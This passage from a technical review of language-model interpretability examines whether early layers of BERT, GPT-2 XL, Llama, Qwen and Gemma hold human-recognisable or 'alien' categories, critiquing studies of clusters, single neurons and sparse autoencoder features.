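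### Human and artificial annotators

Matching against lists can only find categories that are on the lists, so Dalvi and colleagues had their three annotators judge 279 randomly chosen clusters. After settling their disagreements, the annotators judged 243 clusters (87.1%) meaningful and 36 (12.9%) not meaningful.

All 279 clusters came from BERT's last layer, because annotation was too expensive to repeat for the others. The 87.1% therefore describes only that layer, and the clusters in early layers are of a different kind. For example, clusters based on letter strings dominate at the embeddings but made up only 20 of the 1,000 clusters in the last layer.

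The annotators produced 174 labels, 152 of them about meaning. Some were much finer than any standard tag, such as one that distinguished decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for money. Another cluster grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper". Linguists would not have had a label for this group, but people recognize the stereotype immediately.

Annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a cluster was meaningful, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But this figure compares each annotator with the final answers, which the annotators had helped to decide, so agreement between any two of them was probably lower. A useful control would be to mix in groups of random words and see how often people call those meaningful, since people who are asked to look for a connection among 20 words can easily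 find one.

Language models have since made it practical to label many more clusters. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) had ChatGPT annotate clusters and judged its labels accurate and richer in meaning than the human ones. Their published collection contains 39,000 annotated concepts, compared with the 279 clusters that people had labelled for BERT. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often gave more consistent and expressive labels than people for 500 clusters from models of computer code. It also describes a typical mistake in which the labelling model, without the surrounding code, called "<" an opening bracket when it marked a constraint on a type. A plausible label can therefore be wrong, and consistency won't reveal the error if the labeller repeats it.

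Clustering also takes less computation now. K-means is faster than Ward's method and can handle far more data, but its groups may be less coherent, as Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. They propose learning a fixed set of representative concepts instead, which takes about as much computation as K-means. The choice of algorithm matters for claims about alien categories, because an incoherent cluster may come from the algorithm rather than the model.

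### Clusters in Llama and Qwen

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) provide a recent counterpart to the BERT-era results in *Beyond Linear Concepts*. They clustered 100,000 token positions at every layer of several models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers) and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They kept word pieces separate, which removes the averaging problem. Their algorithm groups tokens in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned, whereas Ward's method forces every word into a cluster.

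About 65% of tokens belonged to a cluster in the early layers, and about 40% in the later ones. The early clusters were also better separated. So early layers seem to sort tokens into fairly distinct groups, but about a third of the tokens there belong to none, and the results don't show what the model does with those. The researchers also compressed the activations to 50 dimensions before clustering, and this distorted distances most in the early layers, so some of the separation could come from the compression.

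Specht and colleagues then had another language model classify each cluster as semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear. The syntactic share stayed relatively high through the first half of Llama and the first two thirds of Qwen, then fell as mixed clusters became more common. ConceptX found syntactic tags mainly in the upper half, but it used a narrower definition of "syntactic". Specht and colleagues told the labelling model to include grammatical function, word form, punctuation, formatting, subword structure and sentence position, so a cluster of tokens that share the letters "ace" would count as syntactic in their study but lexical in ConceptX. The two studies may well have found similar clusters. Neither study's labels can distinguish a cluster based on the letters -ed from one based on the past tense.

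The labelling model hardly ever chose "unclear". In Llama, 45.7% of the 9,398 clusters were semantic, 45.1% syntactic and 9.1% mixed, leaving about 0.1% unclear. For Qwen's 11,496 clusters, the three shares add up to 100.0%. Human annotators had rejected 12.9% of their sample from BERT. The dense clusters in newer models may be that readable, but it seems at least as likely that a language model will find a pattern in almost anything when asked for one. "Word form" and "topic" are broad enough to fit most groups of tokens. In a separate step, the model gave each cluster a short name, under instructions to describe word fragments by their grammatical function and avoid labels like "fragments". Both steps would probably have missed a category that fits no human one.

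The most interesting result for early layers comes from comparing English and Mandarin. Specht and colleagues clustered tokens from both languages together. Then, for each of 5,000 pairs of sentences that are translations of each other, they measured the proportion of cluster membership that the two sentences shared, and subtracted the proportion for randomly paired sentences. In Llama, the excess peaked at 9.8 percentage points in the third layer of 32. In Qwen3-8B, it peaked at 10.1 points in the ninth layer of 36, and in Qwen3-32B, at 8.2 points in the eleventh layer of 64. In GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, it never exceeded 0.4 points.

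All three large peaks fall within the first quarter of the model. English and Mandarin words share almost no spelling, so clusters that contain both can hardly be based on letter strings. Among the shared clusters that the labelling model classified, the early excess came mainly from semantic ones. These results fit the lexical fields in BERT's lower layers and suggest that those fields are more than a side effect of English spelling. However, most translations also share digits, punctuation and sometimes names, and much of the excess came from unlabelled clusters.

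## Single neurons and the claim of alien categories in GPT-2 XL

Neurons are part of the model, whereas clusters depend partly on researchers' choices, such as how many clusters there should be. The tokens that activate a neuron most strongly form a category of sorts, and we can check whether a person would recognize it. The boldest published claim that early layers contain alien categories is based on categories of this kind from the first two of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers.

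### What early neurons respond to

Earlier surveys mostly found simple patterns. In 2021 Geva and colleagues asked annotators to read the passages that most strongly activated each neuron in a sample from a 16-layer model. They found recurring patterns for every neuron. In the lower layers these were mostly shallow, such as passages that all end in the same word, while shared topics were more common in the upper layers.

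Voita and colleagues (2023) studied versions of Meta's OPT model with up to 66 billion parameters. Many neurons in the early layers activated only for particular tokens or n-grams, which are short fixed sequences of tokens. Many others never activated on a large, varied collection of text.

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for expressions that span several tokens, such as "social security". Individual early neurons tended to respond to many unrelated expressions, so it took several neurons together to identify one expression reliably. Superposition would produce this pattern.

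### Scoring explanations for 307,200 neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL automatically. They ran 64-token excerpts of internet text through the model and recorded each neuron's activation at each token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations and asked for a short explanation, such as "words for movement on foot".

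They then gave GPT-4 only the explanation and some text, and asked it to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The score is essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations:

score = corr(real activations, predicted activations).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the neuron's behaviour scores about 0. If the explanation is "words for movement on foot", but the neuron is active at many words for food as well as at "tiptoed" and "danced", GPT-4 will fail to predict the activity at the food words and the score will drop.

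*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports an average score of 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations. OpenAI's summary of the work, published under the same title, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about one in 300) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

Low scores can have several causes besides the model's categories being foreign to us. GPT-4's explanations were often too broad. Explanations by people scored higher, though still low, and more capable explainer models also did better, so some of the failures are due to the explainer. The method also uses short explanations, which won't fit a neuron that responds to five unrelated but ordinary things.

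The scores also fall with depth, so this method explains the early layers of GPT-2 XL best. One likely reason is that early neurons depend heavily on the current token and little on its context. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on the method, describes a baseline that uses no explanations and just looks up a neuron's typical activation for each token. This baseline can't fully predict some neurons, such as one that activates for "together" only after "get", and one that activates for "had" when the text describes how things could have been different. Bills and colleagues found many of the less trivial neurons, including some for similes, by comparing neurons with this kind of baseline.

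The 1,000 well-explained neurons are weaker evidence for human categories than their high scores suggest. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined GPT-4's explanations and found high error rates even among the explanations with the highest confidence. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they also found little or no evidence that the neurons do in the model what the explanations describe.

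OpenAI suggests two reasons why a neuron might be hard to describe briefly. It could be polysemantic, or it could represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. Only the second kind of neuron would represent an alien category. Later studies tended not to distinguish between the two.

### " Library", " kinderg", "menu"

A team led by Michael Pichat reused OpenAI's data in two 2024 studies, *Neuropsychology of AI* and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*. Both cover all 6,400 neurons in each of layers 0 and 1. For each neuron, the researchers took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation. They chose 100 because they suspected that five top excerpts would reveal only a narrow part of a neuron's category.

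They treat a token's average activation as its degree of membership in the neuron's category. To measure how alike two tokens are, they use the cosine similarity of the tokens' embeddings u and v in GPT-2 XL:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The researchers then compare each token with the next one in the ranking, which gives 99 pairs per neuron. If tokens with similar degrees of membership are also similar in meaning, these pairs should have high cosines.

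The average was 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1, which the researchers consider low. Their best-known illustration is neuron 163 in layer 1. Its ranking contains " Library", " kinderg" (the start of "kindergarten") and "menu" in a row, and the activations of the first two are almost identical, at 2.09 and 2.11. (The spaces belong to the tokens, since GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it.)

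The second study tests whether similarity changes with activation. It compares the 21 lowest-activation pairs among a neuron's 100 tokens with the 21 highest-activation pairs.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, all pairs | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Average cosine, 21 lowest pairs | 0.364 | 0.393 |
| Average cosine, 21 highest pairs | 0.417 | 0.459 |
| Neurons in which the highest pairs are more similar | 76% | 82% |
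| Neurons in which the difference is significant | 30% | 37% |

The rise is small but seems real, since chance alone would make the difference significant in only about 5% of neurons. Most of the rise occurs near the top of the ranking, where the average cosine reaches 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1.

The researchers explain both results by proposing that a neuron combines several sub-categories, which it takes from neurons in the previous layer. Two tokens from different sub-categories can then have the same activation, which would explain why neighbours in the ranking are often dissimilar. The tokens that activate the neuron most strongly would belong to several sub-categories at once, so they have more in common. The researchers compare these tokens to prototypes, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's term for the most representative members of a human category.

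So far this is a hypothesis about how neurons add up their inputs. The team also concludes that the neuron's category as a whole is an alien concept, "which it effectively is for our human cognition", and that it comes close to human meaning only at its peak. They consider even the word "polysemantic" anthropocentric. In their view, we call the category a mixture because we have no concept that covers all of it, much as the inhabitants of a flat world would see a solid object only as a series of separate slices.

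### Is 0.38 a low similarity?

Judging whether neighbouring tokens are dissimilar requires a baseline, such as the average cosine of two random tokens from GPT-2 XL's vocabulary, which neither study reports. *Neuropsychology of AI* compares the averages with 0.5, the midpoint between 0 and 1, but cosines need not be spread evenly over that range. If random pairs average 0.1, then 0.38 indicates considerable similarity, but if they average 0.35, the neuron's tokens are barely more alike than random ones. GPT-2 XL's embeddings are public, so anyone could compute this baseline in a few minutes.

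The team's own checks show that the midpoint means little. When they repeated the measurements with three other sets of embeddings, the averages ranged from 0.53 to 0.59, so by the 0.5 standard the same neighbouring tokens are dissimilar in GPT-2 XL's embeddings and similar in all three others. The researchers prefer GPT-2 XL's embeddings because these distinguish more sharply between tokens and use the same tokenization as the neurons. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing an embedding, but they don't justify the cutoff.

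We would also need to know how similar the members of a human category are on the same measure. Suppose the names of European countries have an average cosine of 0.45 with each other, and words for kitchen equipment have an average of 0.35. An average of 0.38 would then be normal for an everyday human category.

Several of the statistical tests would give much the same result for almost any neuron:

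- The team counts a pair as having a low cosine if it falls in the bottom tenth of the range between the neuron's lowest and highest cosines. About 5% of pairs do, which the team compares with an expected 1%. But a bell curve with the same average and spread would put roughly 6% of pairs there.
- The team also looks for statistical outliers, pairs whose cosines are exceptionally low for their neuron. They find about 0.15 per neuron. Among 99 values from a bell curve, the usual definition of an outlier would give about 0.35 at the low end, so such pairs are rarer than a bell curve predicts.
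- Tokens with the same activation, to two decimal places, have an average cosine of 0.375 in layer 0 and 0.406 in layer 1. The team tests whether each neuron's average for these pairs is below the third quartile, the value that three quarters of its cosines fall below. It is below in every neuron. But an average is nearly always below the third quartile, whatever the neuron does.

The example of " Library", " kinderg" and "menu" also comes from the second test. Outliers make up about one pair in 660 in layer 1, so the example shows the rarest kind of neighbour in the ranking. *Neuropsychology of AI* acknowledges that the phenomenon is marginal when measured by outliers.

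A fairer test of the team's claim would compare neighbouring tokens with tokens far apart in the *same* neuron's ranking. If neighbours are no more alike than distant tokens, then activation level carries little information about meaning within the top 100. The equal-activation result suggests this is roughly true, since those pairs have almost the same average cosine as all neighbouring pairs. But the category could still be coherent. If a neuron responded only to colour words, neighbours and distant tokens might be equally similar because every token in the ranking would be a colour.

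Human categories often fail the same test. Most people would probably call a lamp and a rug about equally good examples of furniture, though the two have little in common. *Neuropsychology of AI* itself reviews a long debate among psychologists about whether human categories rest on similarity at all. Ad hoc categories, for example, group things around a purpose, such as things to save from a burning house. Children, passports and photo albums are not much alike, yet anyone can understand the category.

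The paper also explains family resemblance, Wittgenstein's idea that the members of a category may have no single trait in common. In its example, a prototype has traits 1, 2, 3 and 4. One member has traits 1, 2, 5 and 6, and another has 3, 4, 7 and 8. If we represent each item as a list of eight ones and zeros marking which traits it has, the two members have a cosine of 0 with each other but 0.5 with the prototype. Members far from the prototype can therefore be very different from each other, while those close to it must be similar. The second study found this pattern in GPT-2 XL, and the example shows that it also follows from a standard theory of human categories.

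### Fragments and averages

Many of the tokens in these rankings are pieces of words, which may explain the most extreme pairs. The eight outlier pairs that *Neuropsychology of AI* lists from layer 1 all contain a fragment. They include " cogn" with " Eleanor", " quar" with " valuable" and " exposures" with " camoufl".

Neuron 16 in layer 0 makes the problem clearer. The paper lists ten outlier pairs for it, which makes it look exceptionally incoherent. Each pair contains a complete word and a fragment. The complete words include "generates", "listens", "behaves", "opens", "establishes" and "begins", all third-person singular verbs. The fragments include "overwhel", "convin", "retrie" and "interven", which are the beginnings of verbs. The neuron is easy to describe in grammatical terms, and its low cosines probably reflect a difference between the embeddings of whole words and of fragments.

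The embeddings are also the same in every context and come from before layer 0 has processed anything. If a neuron detects a property that the embeddings don't represent prominently, the tokens that activate it will have low cosines with each other even if the property is simple. Typography can also affect the cosines. " Library" has a capital letter and a leading space, and "menu" has neither, so part of the distance between them may not reflect a difference in meaning.

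Typography might explain some of the rise in similarity at the top of the rankings. For five of the eight neurons with printed lists, the most similar neighbours are two forms of one word, such as " Casino" and " casino" (0.864) or " Manager" and " manager" (0.937). If a neuron responds mainly to one word, that word's variants will tend to rank near the top and have very high cosines with each other. The lists do not give the ranks of these pairs, but the team could test this explanation by removing variants of the same word and measuring the rise again.

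Averaging activations over contexts loses information in a different way. The neuron that activates for "together" only after "get" will have a modest average for "together", because the word usually follows something else, so its simple rule would disappear from the ranking. A rare token, by contrast, can get a high average from a few occurrences in the right context. The researchers accept that leaving out context is a limitation, but they also see an advantage, because tokens with high averages depend less on any one context. The loss may be fairly small in the first two layers, but any category that depends on context will look more chaotic than it is.

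### Reading the token lists

Neither study asked people to describe the neurons' tokens, but readers can try this using the appendix to *Neuropsychology of AI*, which lists tokens for neurons 0 to 3 of each layer. The researchers seem to have picked these neurons by number rather than for how their tokens look. The table gives a few tokens from each list and a possible description.

| Layer, neuron | Some of the tokens | Possible description |
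|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Memphis, Munich, Melbourne, Meyer, albums, uploads, venues | Begins with "m"; media and events |
| 0, 1 | Gamer, Beach, Recreation, Pavilion, robe, parole, affidavit | Leisure; law |
| 0, 2 | calm, guilty, happy, safe, quiet, okay, sorry, atts | Short words for states; short answers; word pieces |
| 0, 3 | alike, related, kinds, types, favorite, prefers, roadside | Likeness; liking; "side" |
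| 1, 0 | tweaked, modified, dyed, disguised, Medicare, Rubio, zombies | Altering things; American politics; a mixed remainder |
| 1, 1 | Mexico, Honduras, Roberto, Juan, NYPD, goalkeeper, departures | Latin America; police; football; leaving |
| 1, 2 | Guardiola, Wenger, captain, chef, mayors, management, cmd | People in charge; computing |
| 1, 3 | headphones, audio, voice, listeners, impedance, replied, adjust | Sound; replying; adjusting |

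Neuron 2 in layer 1 groups the football managers Pep Guardiola and Arsène Wenger with chefs, captains and mayors. A standard word list might separate sport from cookery and government, but people can easily see what the jobs have in common. Neuron 3 in layer 0 makes a stranger grouping, of words for similarity with words for preference, but English uses "like" for both, and two variants of "Like" are the most similar neighbours in the neuron's ranking. If the grouping comes from this ambiguity in English, people could explain it without much difficulty, even though it would be hard to translate.

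These descriptions are informal. As with BERT's clusters, a proper test would mix shuffled lists in with the real ones and check whether annotators' descriptions predicted further tokens. Most rows of the table also include tokens that the descriptions don't explain, especially for neuron 0 in layer 1. Still, the lists look much more like mixtures of familiar categories than like evidence of concepts that people cannot grasp.

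### A mixture or a single alien category

Neuron 113 in layer 1 is the paper's main example of a neuron with equal activations for tokens that have different meanings. Its list pairs "tobacco" with "Croatia", "Denmark" with "vanilla", and "rye" with "Gentleman". The whole list contains tokens related to alcohol and tobacco, sweet foods, and European countries, along with some that fit none of these categories.

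A neuron adds up weighted inputs, so we can work out what an ordinary mixture would look like. Suppose this neuron gives one point for sweet food, one for alcohol or tobacco and one for European countries. "Vanilla", "tobacco" and "Croatia" get one point each and end up side by side in the ranking, despite their different meanings. Sweet alcoholic drinks, such as liqueurs, get two points and rank above all three, so the tokens near the top will tend to resemble each other more than those further down.

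This produces both of the team's findings from three familiar categories. It is also close to the mechanism the team proposes, so the dispute is mainly about whether the total counts as a concept. Pichat's team can reply that abstraction always joins previously separate things. A list that includes bats and whales would also look like a mixture to someone without the concept of a mammal.

But the concept of a mammal does more than join two lists, because it lets us predict that a newly discovered mammal will produce milk. For the neuron's category to be more than a mixture, the model would have to treat its members alike in some further way. One weak reason to think it might is that the neuron adds the same vector to the running list, scaled by its activation, whether "tobacco" or "Croatia" activated it. However, many other neurons are active at the same token, and later layers could use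 them to tell the two apart. Cosine similarities between the input embeddings can't settle this because they don't measure what the model does next.

The team's account of where the sub-categories come from also has a gap, because it derives them from neurons in the previous layer, and layer 0 has no previous layer. Layer 0's neurons receive the embeddings and the output of the first attention part, but they show the same low similarities and the same rise at the top. Inherited sub-categories can't explain the pattern in layer 0, and whatever does cause it might also be at work in layer 1.

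Of the three senses of "alien", the studies support at most *uninterpreted* for some categories, and even that seems too strong for several neurons. They provide no evidence of *inexpressible* categories, since nobody tried and failed to express them.

### The 2025 follow-up

In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of inherited sub-categories more directly. For each neuron in layer 1, they found the ten neurons in layer 0 with the strongest connections to it. They defined a sub-category as the tokens in the top 100 of both the layer 1 neuron and one of those ten. If neuron 113 shares "whiskey", "alcohol" and "tobacco" with one earlier neuron and "Denmark" and "Finland" with another, each group counts as a sub-category.

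They then measured how similar each token was, on average, to the tokens in every sub-category. Their theory predicts that the most strongly activating tokens will be close to several sub-categories at once. Only 614 of the 6,400 neurons had enough shared tokens for the main comparison. Among each neuron's top 100 tokens, the ten with the lowest activations had an average similarity of 0.399, and the ten with the highest had 0.427. The difference was in the predicted direction in 78% of neurons but significant in only 23%.

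A difference of 0.027 is small enough that a detail of the method might produce much of it. The tokens in a sub-category also belong to the neuron's top 100, and the team does not mention leaving a token out of its own group, so the procedure as described compares some tokens with groups that include themselves. A token has a cosine of 1 with itself, which raises the average from 0.40 to 0.46 in a group of ten tokens whose cosines are otherwise about 0.4. If highly activating tokens belong to more groups, as the team's theory predicts, their averages are raised in this way more often.

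Pichat and colleagues also report much stronger correlations, between 0.78 and 0.85, between activation rank and similarity. They calculated these for an "average neuron", which they built from 612 real ones by averaging all the tokens at rank 1, all those at rank 2, and so on. Averaging removes most of the variation between neurons, so a weak tendency can turn into an almost perfect curve. The correlations are evidence of a trend across the layer, but they don't show that activation predicts similarity well in any particular neuron.

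The same averaging complicates a further analysis of 463 neurons with exactly four sub-categories. A single dimension accounts for 93.5% of the variation, and similarity to all four sub-categories increases together along it. The researchers interpret this as partial convergence of the sub-categories. But averaging over hundreds of neurons leaves only what the rankings have in common, mostly the rise towards the top, so close agreement would not be surprising even if each neuron's sub-categories were as different as whiskey and Denmark. The researchers note that diagrams for individual neurons follow the same main trends, though they give no comparable figure for those.

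Their review of the team's earlier work contains a more useful result about alien categories. The tokens that a layer 1 neuron shares with one earlier neuron are more alike than that earlier neuron's full set of 100 tokens. We would expect this if a mixed neuron can be separated into more coherent groups. The result doesn't rule out an alien category made from those groups, but it makes the simpler explanation more plausible.

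Researchers agree less on whether a neuron's activation level can separate its sub-categories. Pichat and colleagues report that the sub-categories overlap throughout a neuron's range, so a given activation level does not identify one of them. They also cite Haider and colleagues (2025), who found that polysemantic neurons represented different concepts in distinct activation ranges with little overlap. Both findings could hold, because the two groups used different models and different kinds of text, and Haider and colleagues worked with labelled classification datasets. If Haider and colleagues' result applied to GPT-2 XL's first layers, a neuron's activation level would carry more information about which familiar concept is present than Pichat and colleagues' result suggests.

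### Misleading top examples

All of these methods look mainly at what activates a neuron most. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described a danger of doing this, which they called an interpretability illusion. They collected sentences from several datasets that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences within one dataset often seemed to share a clear theme, but its top sentences in another dataset could seem to share a different one. A description that fitted the examples from one dataset therefore revealed little about the neuron's behaviour elsewhere.

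The illusion affects claims about human categories as much as claims about alien ones. A neuron that seems to match a human category in its top five excerpts may respond to many other things at lower activations. OpenAI's team reduced this risk by also scoring explanations on randomly chosen text, and the scores were lower when they included weaker activations. Pichat's team took the top 100 tokens for the same reason, but GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000, so their rankings still cover only the top 0.2%. The human-looking "prototype" among a neuron's strongest activations may be partly a result of this selection, and the strange mixture just below it may depend on the text OpenAI used. For neuron 113, the top excerpts might be about vanilla if the text came from a collection of recipes, and about Denmark and Croatia if it came from a travel guide.

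## Sparse autoencoder features in early layers

If neuron 113 in GPT-2 XL adds up three ordinary categories (sweet foods, alcohol and tobacco, and European countries), a method that splits sums into their parts should recover them. Sparse autoencoders do this, and their features are usually easier to describe than neurons, particularly in early layers. It is less clear whether the features are the model's own categories. An autoencoder can also produce readable features because of how people trained it, or because texts repeat the same words.

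### How an autoencoder splits an activation

An autoencoder takes an activation list x from one place in the model, such as the output of layer 0. For each feature i in its dictionary, it computes

f_i = max(0, w_i · (x − b) + c_i).

The weights w_i detect a pattern in the list, b is a fixed offset, and c_i sets how strong the pattern must be before the feature becomes active. The autoencoder then rebuilds the list from the active features:

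x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity, so the autoencoder does best when it rebuilds each list from a few features. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making them longer and the activations smaller. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this version.

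As side effects, the penalty shrinks activations and removes weak properties. Suppose a property is present with strength a, and its direction doesn't overlap with any other. The loss is then smallest when the feature's activation is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a property of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.8, and a property of strength 0.1 gets an activation of zero.

Newer designs limit activity in other ways. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest activations for each token, and JumpReLU autoencoders discard activations below a learned threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) used public TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model from Meta. Each autoencoder has 131,072 features to represent a list of 2,048 numbers, and at most 32 are active at any token.

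### Why features read more cleanly than neurons

Bricken's team studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They argue that its typical feature is interpretable. The work started much of the current research, but it doesn't show how features change with depth because the model has only one layer.

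A larger dictionary helps because unrelated properties no longer have to share a unit. Bricken and colleagues also give a reason neurons would mix properties even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

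The mixed neuron gives better predictions even if A and B have nothing in common. This weakens the argument that a strange mixture in GPT-2 XL must be a concept that people lack, since the mixture can be useful without being a concept. The autoencoder's squared error doesn't favor mixing in the same way.

The team also had a reason to think the model itself could use the features. A sparse autoencoder is built much like a feed-forward block, so the model's own blocks can probably read whatever the autoencoder can read from the activations. More powerful methods of splitting activations might recover features that the model can't access. The researchers still took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

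One team training sparse autoencoders looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found no satisfactory one. They used so much training data partly because it made the features look sharper and easier to interpret. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but it means they chose the method partly because its results made sense to them. If an equally accurate way of splitting the activations had produced features nobody could interpret, researchers would probably have discarded it as a failure.

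### What the early features respond to

Andrylie's team looked for features specific to one language, and had GPT-4.1 describe each one from the 40 examples that activated it most strongly. In layers 0 and 2 of Llama 3.2 1B, the English features responded to punctuation, function words, common short phrases and morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words). In a sentence about a band's songwriter, for example, features in layers 0 to 2 responded to "has", "been", "the", "for", "of", "and" and the comma. Features in layers 4 and 8 responded to longer phrases, and some in layer 15 responded to a conversational or formal style.

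Early features in other languages were similar. There were features for grammatical particles in Japanese at layer 0, for single Cyrillic letters and common suffixes in Bulgarian at layers 0 and 1, and for postpositions and vowel signs in Hindi at layers 0 to 4. Grammars and alphabet books routinely list all of these. The strangest features were in later layers, such as a Japanese feature in layer 8 that activated strongly on Bulgarian morphemes.

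This inventory includes only 540 of about two million features. To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens in a language and in at least 98% of the examples. Features for function words and punctuation pass this filter easily, but a feature for kinship words could not, because kinship words don't make up 10% of any ordinary text. We therefore can't conclude that layers 0 and 2 lack features for lexical fields. The change with depth is more informative, since the researchers applied the same filter to every layer and found longer phrases and styles only in later ones.

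They also found features that several languages share. Those shared by nine to 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers, which fits the clusters of English and Mandarin words that Specht and colleagues found in the first quarter of Llama and Qwen. But the frequency filter applied here too, so some of these features may respond to things like commas and digits.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a broader sample of features from Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. They built an agent that proposes a description of a feature, tests it and revises it for up to ten rounds, and applied it to 50 features from each of layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24. On inspection, the layer 0 features often captured pieces of words, capitalization, punctuation or local morphology. The features in layer 6, nearly a quarter of the way through the model, often captured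 associations between words.

Their examples show that the division isn't strict. One layer 0 feature responds to "progress" and related forms, much like a dictionary entry. Another responds to "Mswati" and "Swaziland", which share a few letters but are related because Mswati III is the king of that country. Layer 0 also has features for filenames and for "alone", while layer 6 has one for trucks. A person would easily understand each of these features, although no standard list of word classes includes them all.

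As with the probes and clusters, neither study's descriptions tell us whether a morphological feature follows word form or grammatical class.

Liu's team also amplified each feature and recorded which output words became more likely. Amplifying the "progress" feature promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", which have no established connection to progress. People can name both what activates this feature and what it promotes, but have no obvious single name for the combination. Across all five layers, 215 features had well-supported descriptions of both what activated them and what they promoted. Only about 7% of these had no established link between the two. In another 63.7%, the two were different but related, as with trucks and freight.

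### Why scores rank the layers differently

Published results differ on whether early features are the most interpretable. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) split the attention parts of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, into thousands of simple attention units called Lorsa heads, and compared these with ordinary autoencoder features. Scores for both fell with depth, meaning that they were harder to explain in deeper layers. By contrast, in *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) tested six layers of Gemma-2-2B and found the highest scores at layers 10 and 15.

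| Study | Model (layers) | What earns a high score | Result by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Pythia-160M (12) | A description lets a language model predict when the feature is active | Falls with depth |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B (26) | Texts written to fit the description activate the feature, and near misses don't | Highest at layer 0 |
| Gulko and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B (26) | Some feature responds very differently to two opposed stories | Highest at layers 10 and 15 |

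A feature for commas shows how these results can all be correct. The description "commas" would predict the feature's activations almost perfectly, so it would score well with He's method, a version of the one OpenAI used for neurons. It would also score well in Liu's test, because a text with a comma would activate the feature and a text with a semicolon wouldn't.

In CE-Bench, the same comma feature would score close to zero. The benchmark contains 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. One story about computers describes an immensely powerful machine, and its opposite describes a useless device that can't add two numbers. CE-Bench averages each feature's activation over all the tokens in each story and takes the difference between the two averages. Suppose each story has 200 tokens, with 20 commas in the first and 18 in the second. If the comma feature has an activation of 1 at every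 comma and 0 elsewhere, its averages are 0.10 and 0.09, a difference of 0.01. A feature for powerlessness that has an activation of 1 on 60 tokens of the second story and is inactive in the first would have a difference of 0.30.

CE-Bench therefore rewards features for what a story is about, and a layer full of clear features for commas and suffixes would score badly. It adds a second measure, how far a feature's response to a subject departs from its average response, and comma features would score badly on this too because their response would hardly vary between subjects. Each measure counts only the most responsive feature, so the score reveals little about a typical one. Gulko and colleagues showed that their scores agree fairly well with an established benchmark (rank correlation 0.71), but the autoencoders they used to compare layers had no published scores on that benchmark.

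He et al. suggest that the scores may fall because deeper features mix more properties, or because the method has trouble with features that depend on distant words. If the second explanation is right, early features have an advantage in this test because the reason they activate is visible at the token itself.

Liu's test measures activation coverage, the share of texts written to fit a feature's description that activate the feature, and boundary rejection, the share of near misses that don't. Both averaged 0.960 at layer 0. At layer 6, coverage averaged 0.952 and boundary rejection 0.920. The layers differed more before the agent revised its descriptions, when boundary rejection was 0.936 at layer 0, 0.788 at layer 6 and 0.736 at layer 24. The agent's first descriptions of layer 0 features were already nearly right, which is good evidence that these features follow simple rules.

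A description can have a coverage of 0.960 and still explain less than 96% of what the feature does. Suppose a feature responds to "Mswati" and also, for no apparent reason, to words for cheese. With the description "the name Mswati", every text containing the name would activate the feature, and texts about other kings wouldn't. The description would pass both tests even though it leaves out the words for cheese. Also, when coverage is low, the agent narrows the description and writes new texts, so a feature that responds to a messy category can pass with a tidy description of part of it.

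### A "starts with S" feature that misses "short"

In 2024 Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption, a problem in which a specific feature replaces a more general one on some inputs. They studied features for the first letter of a word, where the correct answer is not in dispute. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature seemed to respond to words beginning with S but stayed inactive for some of them, including "short". A feature specific to "short" was active instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction.

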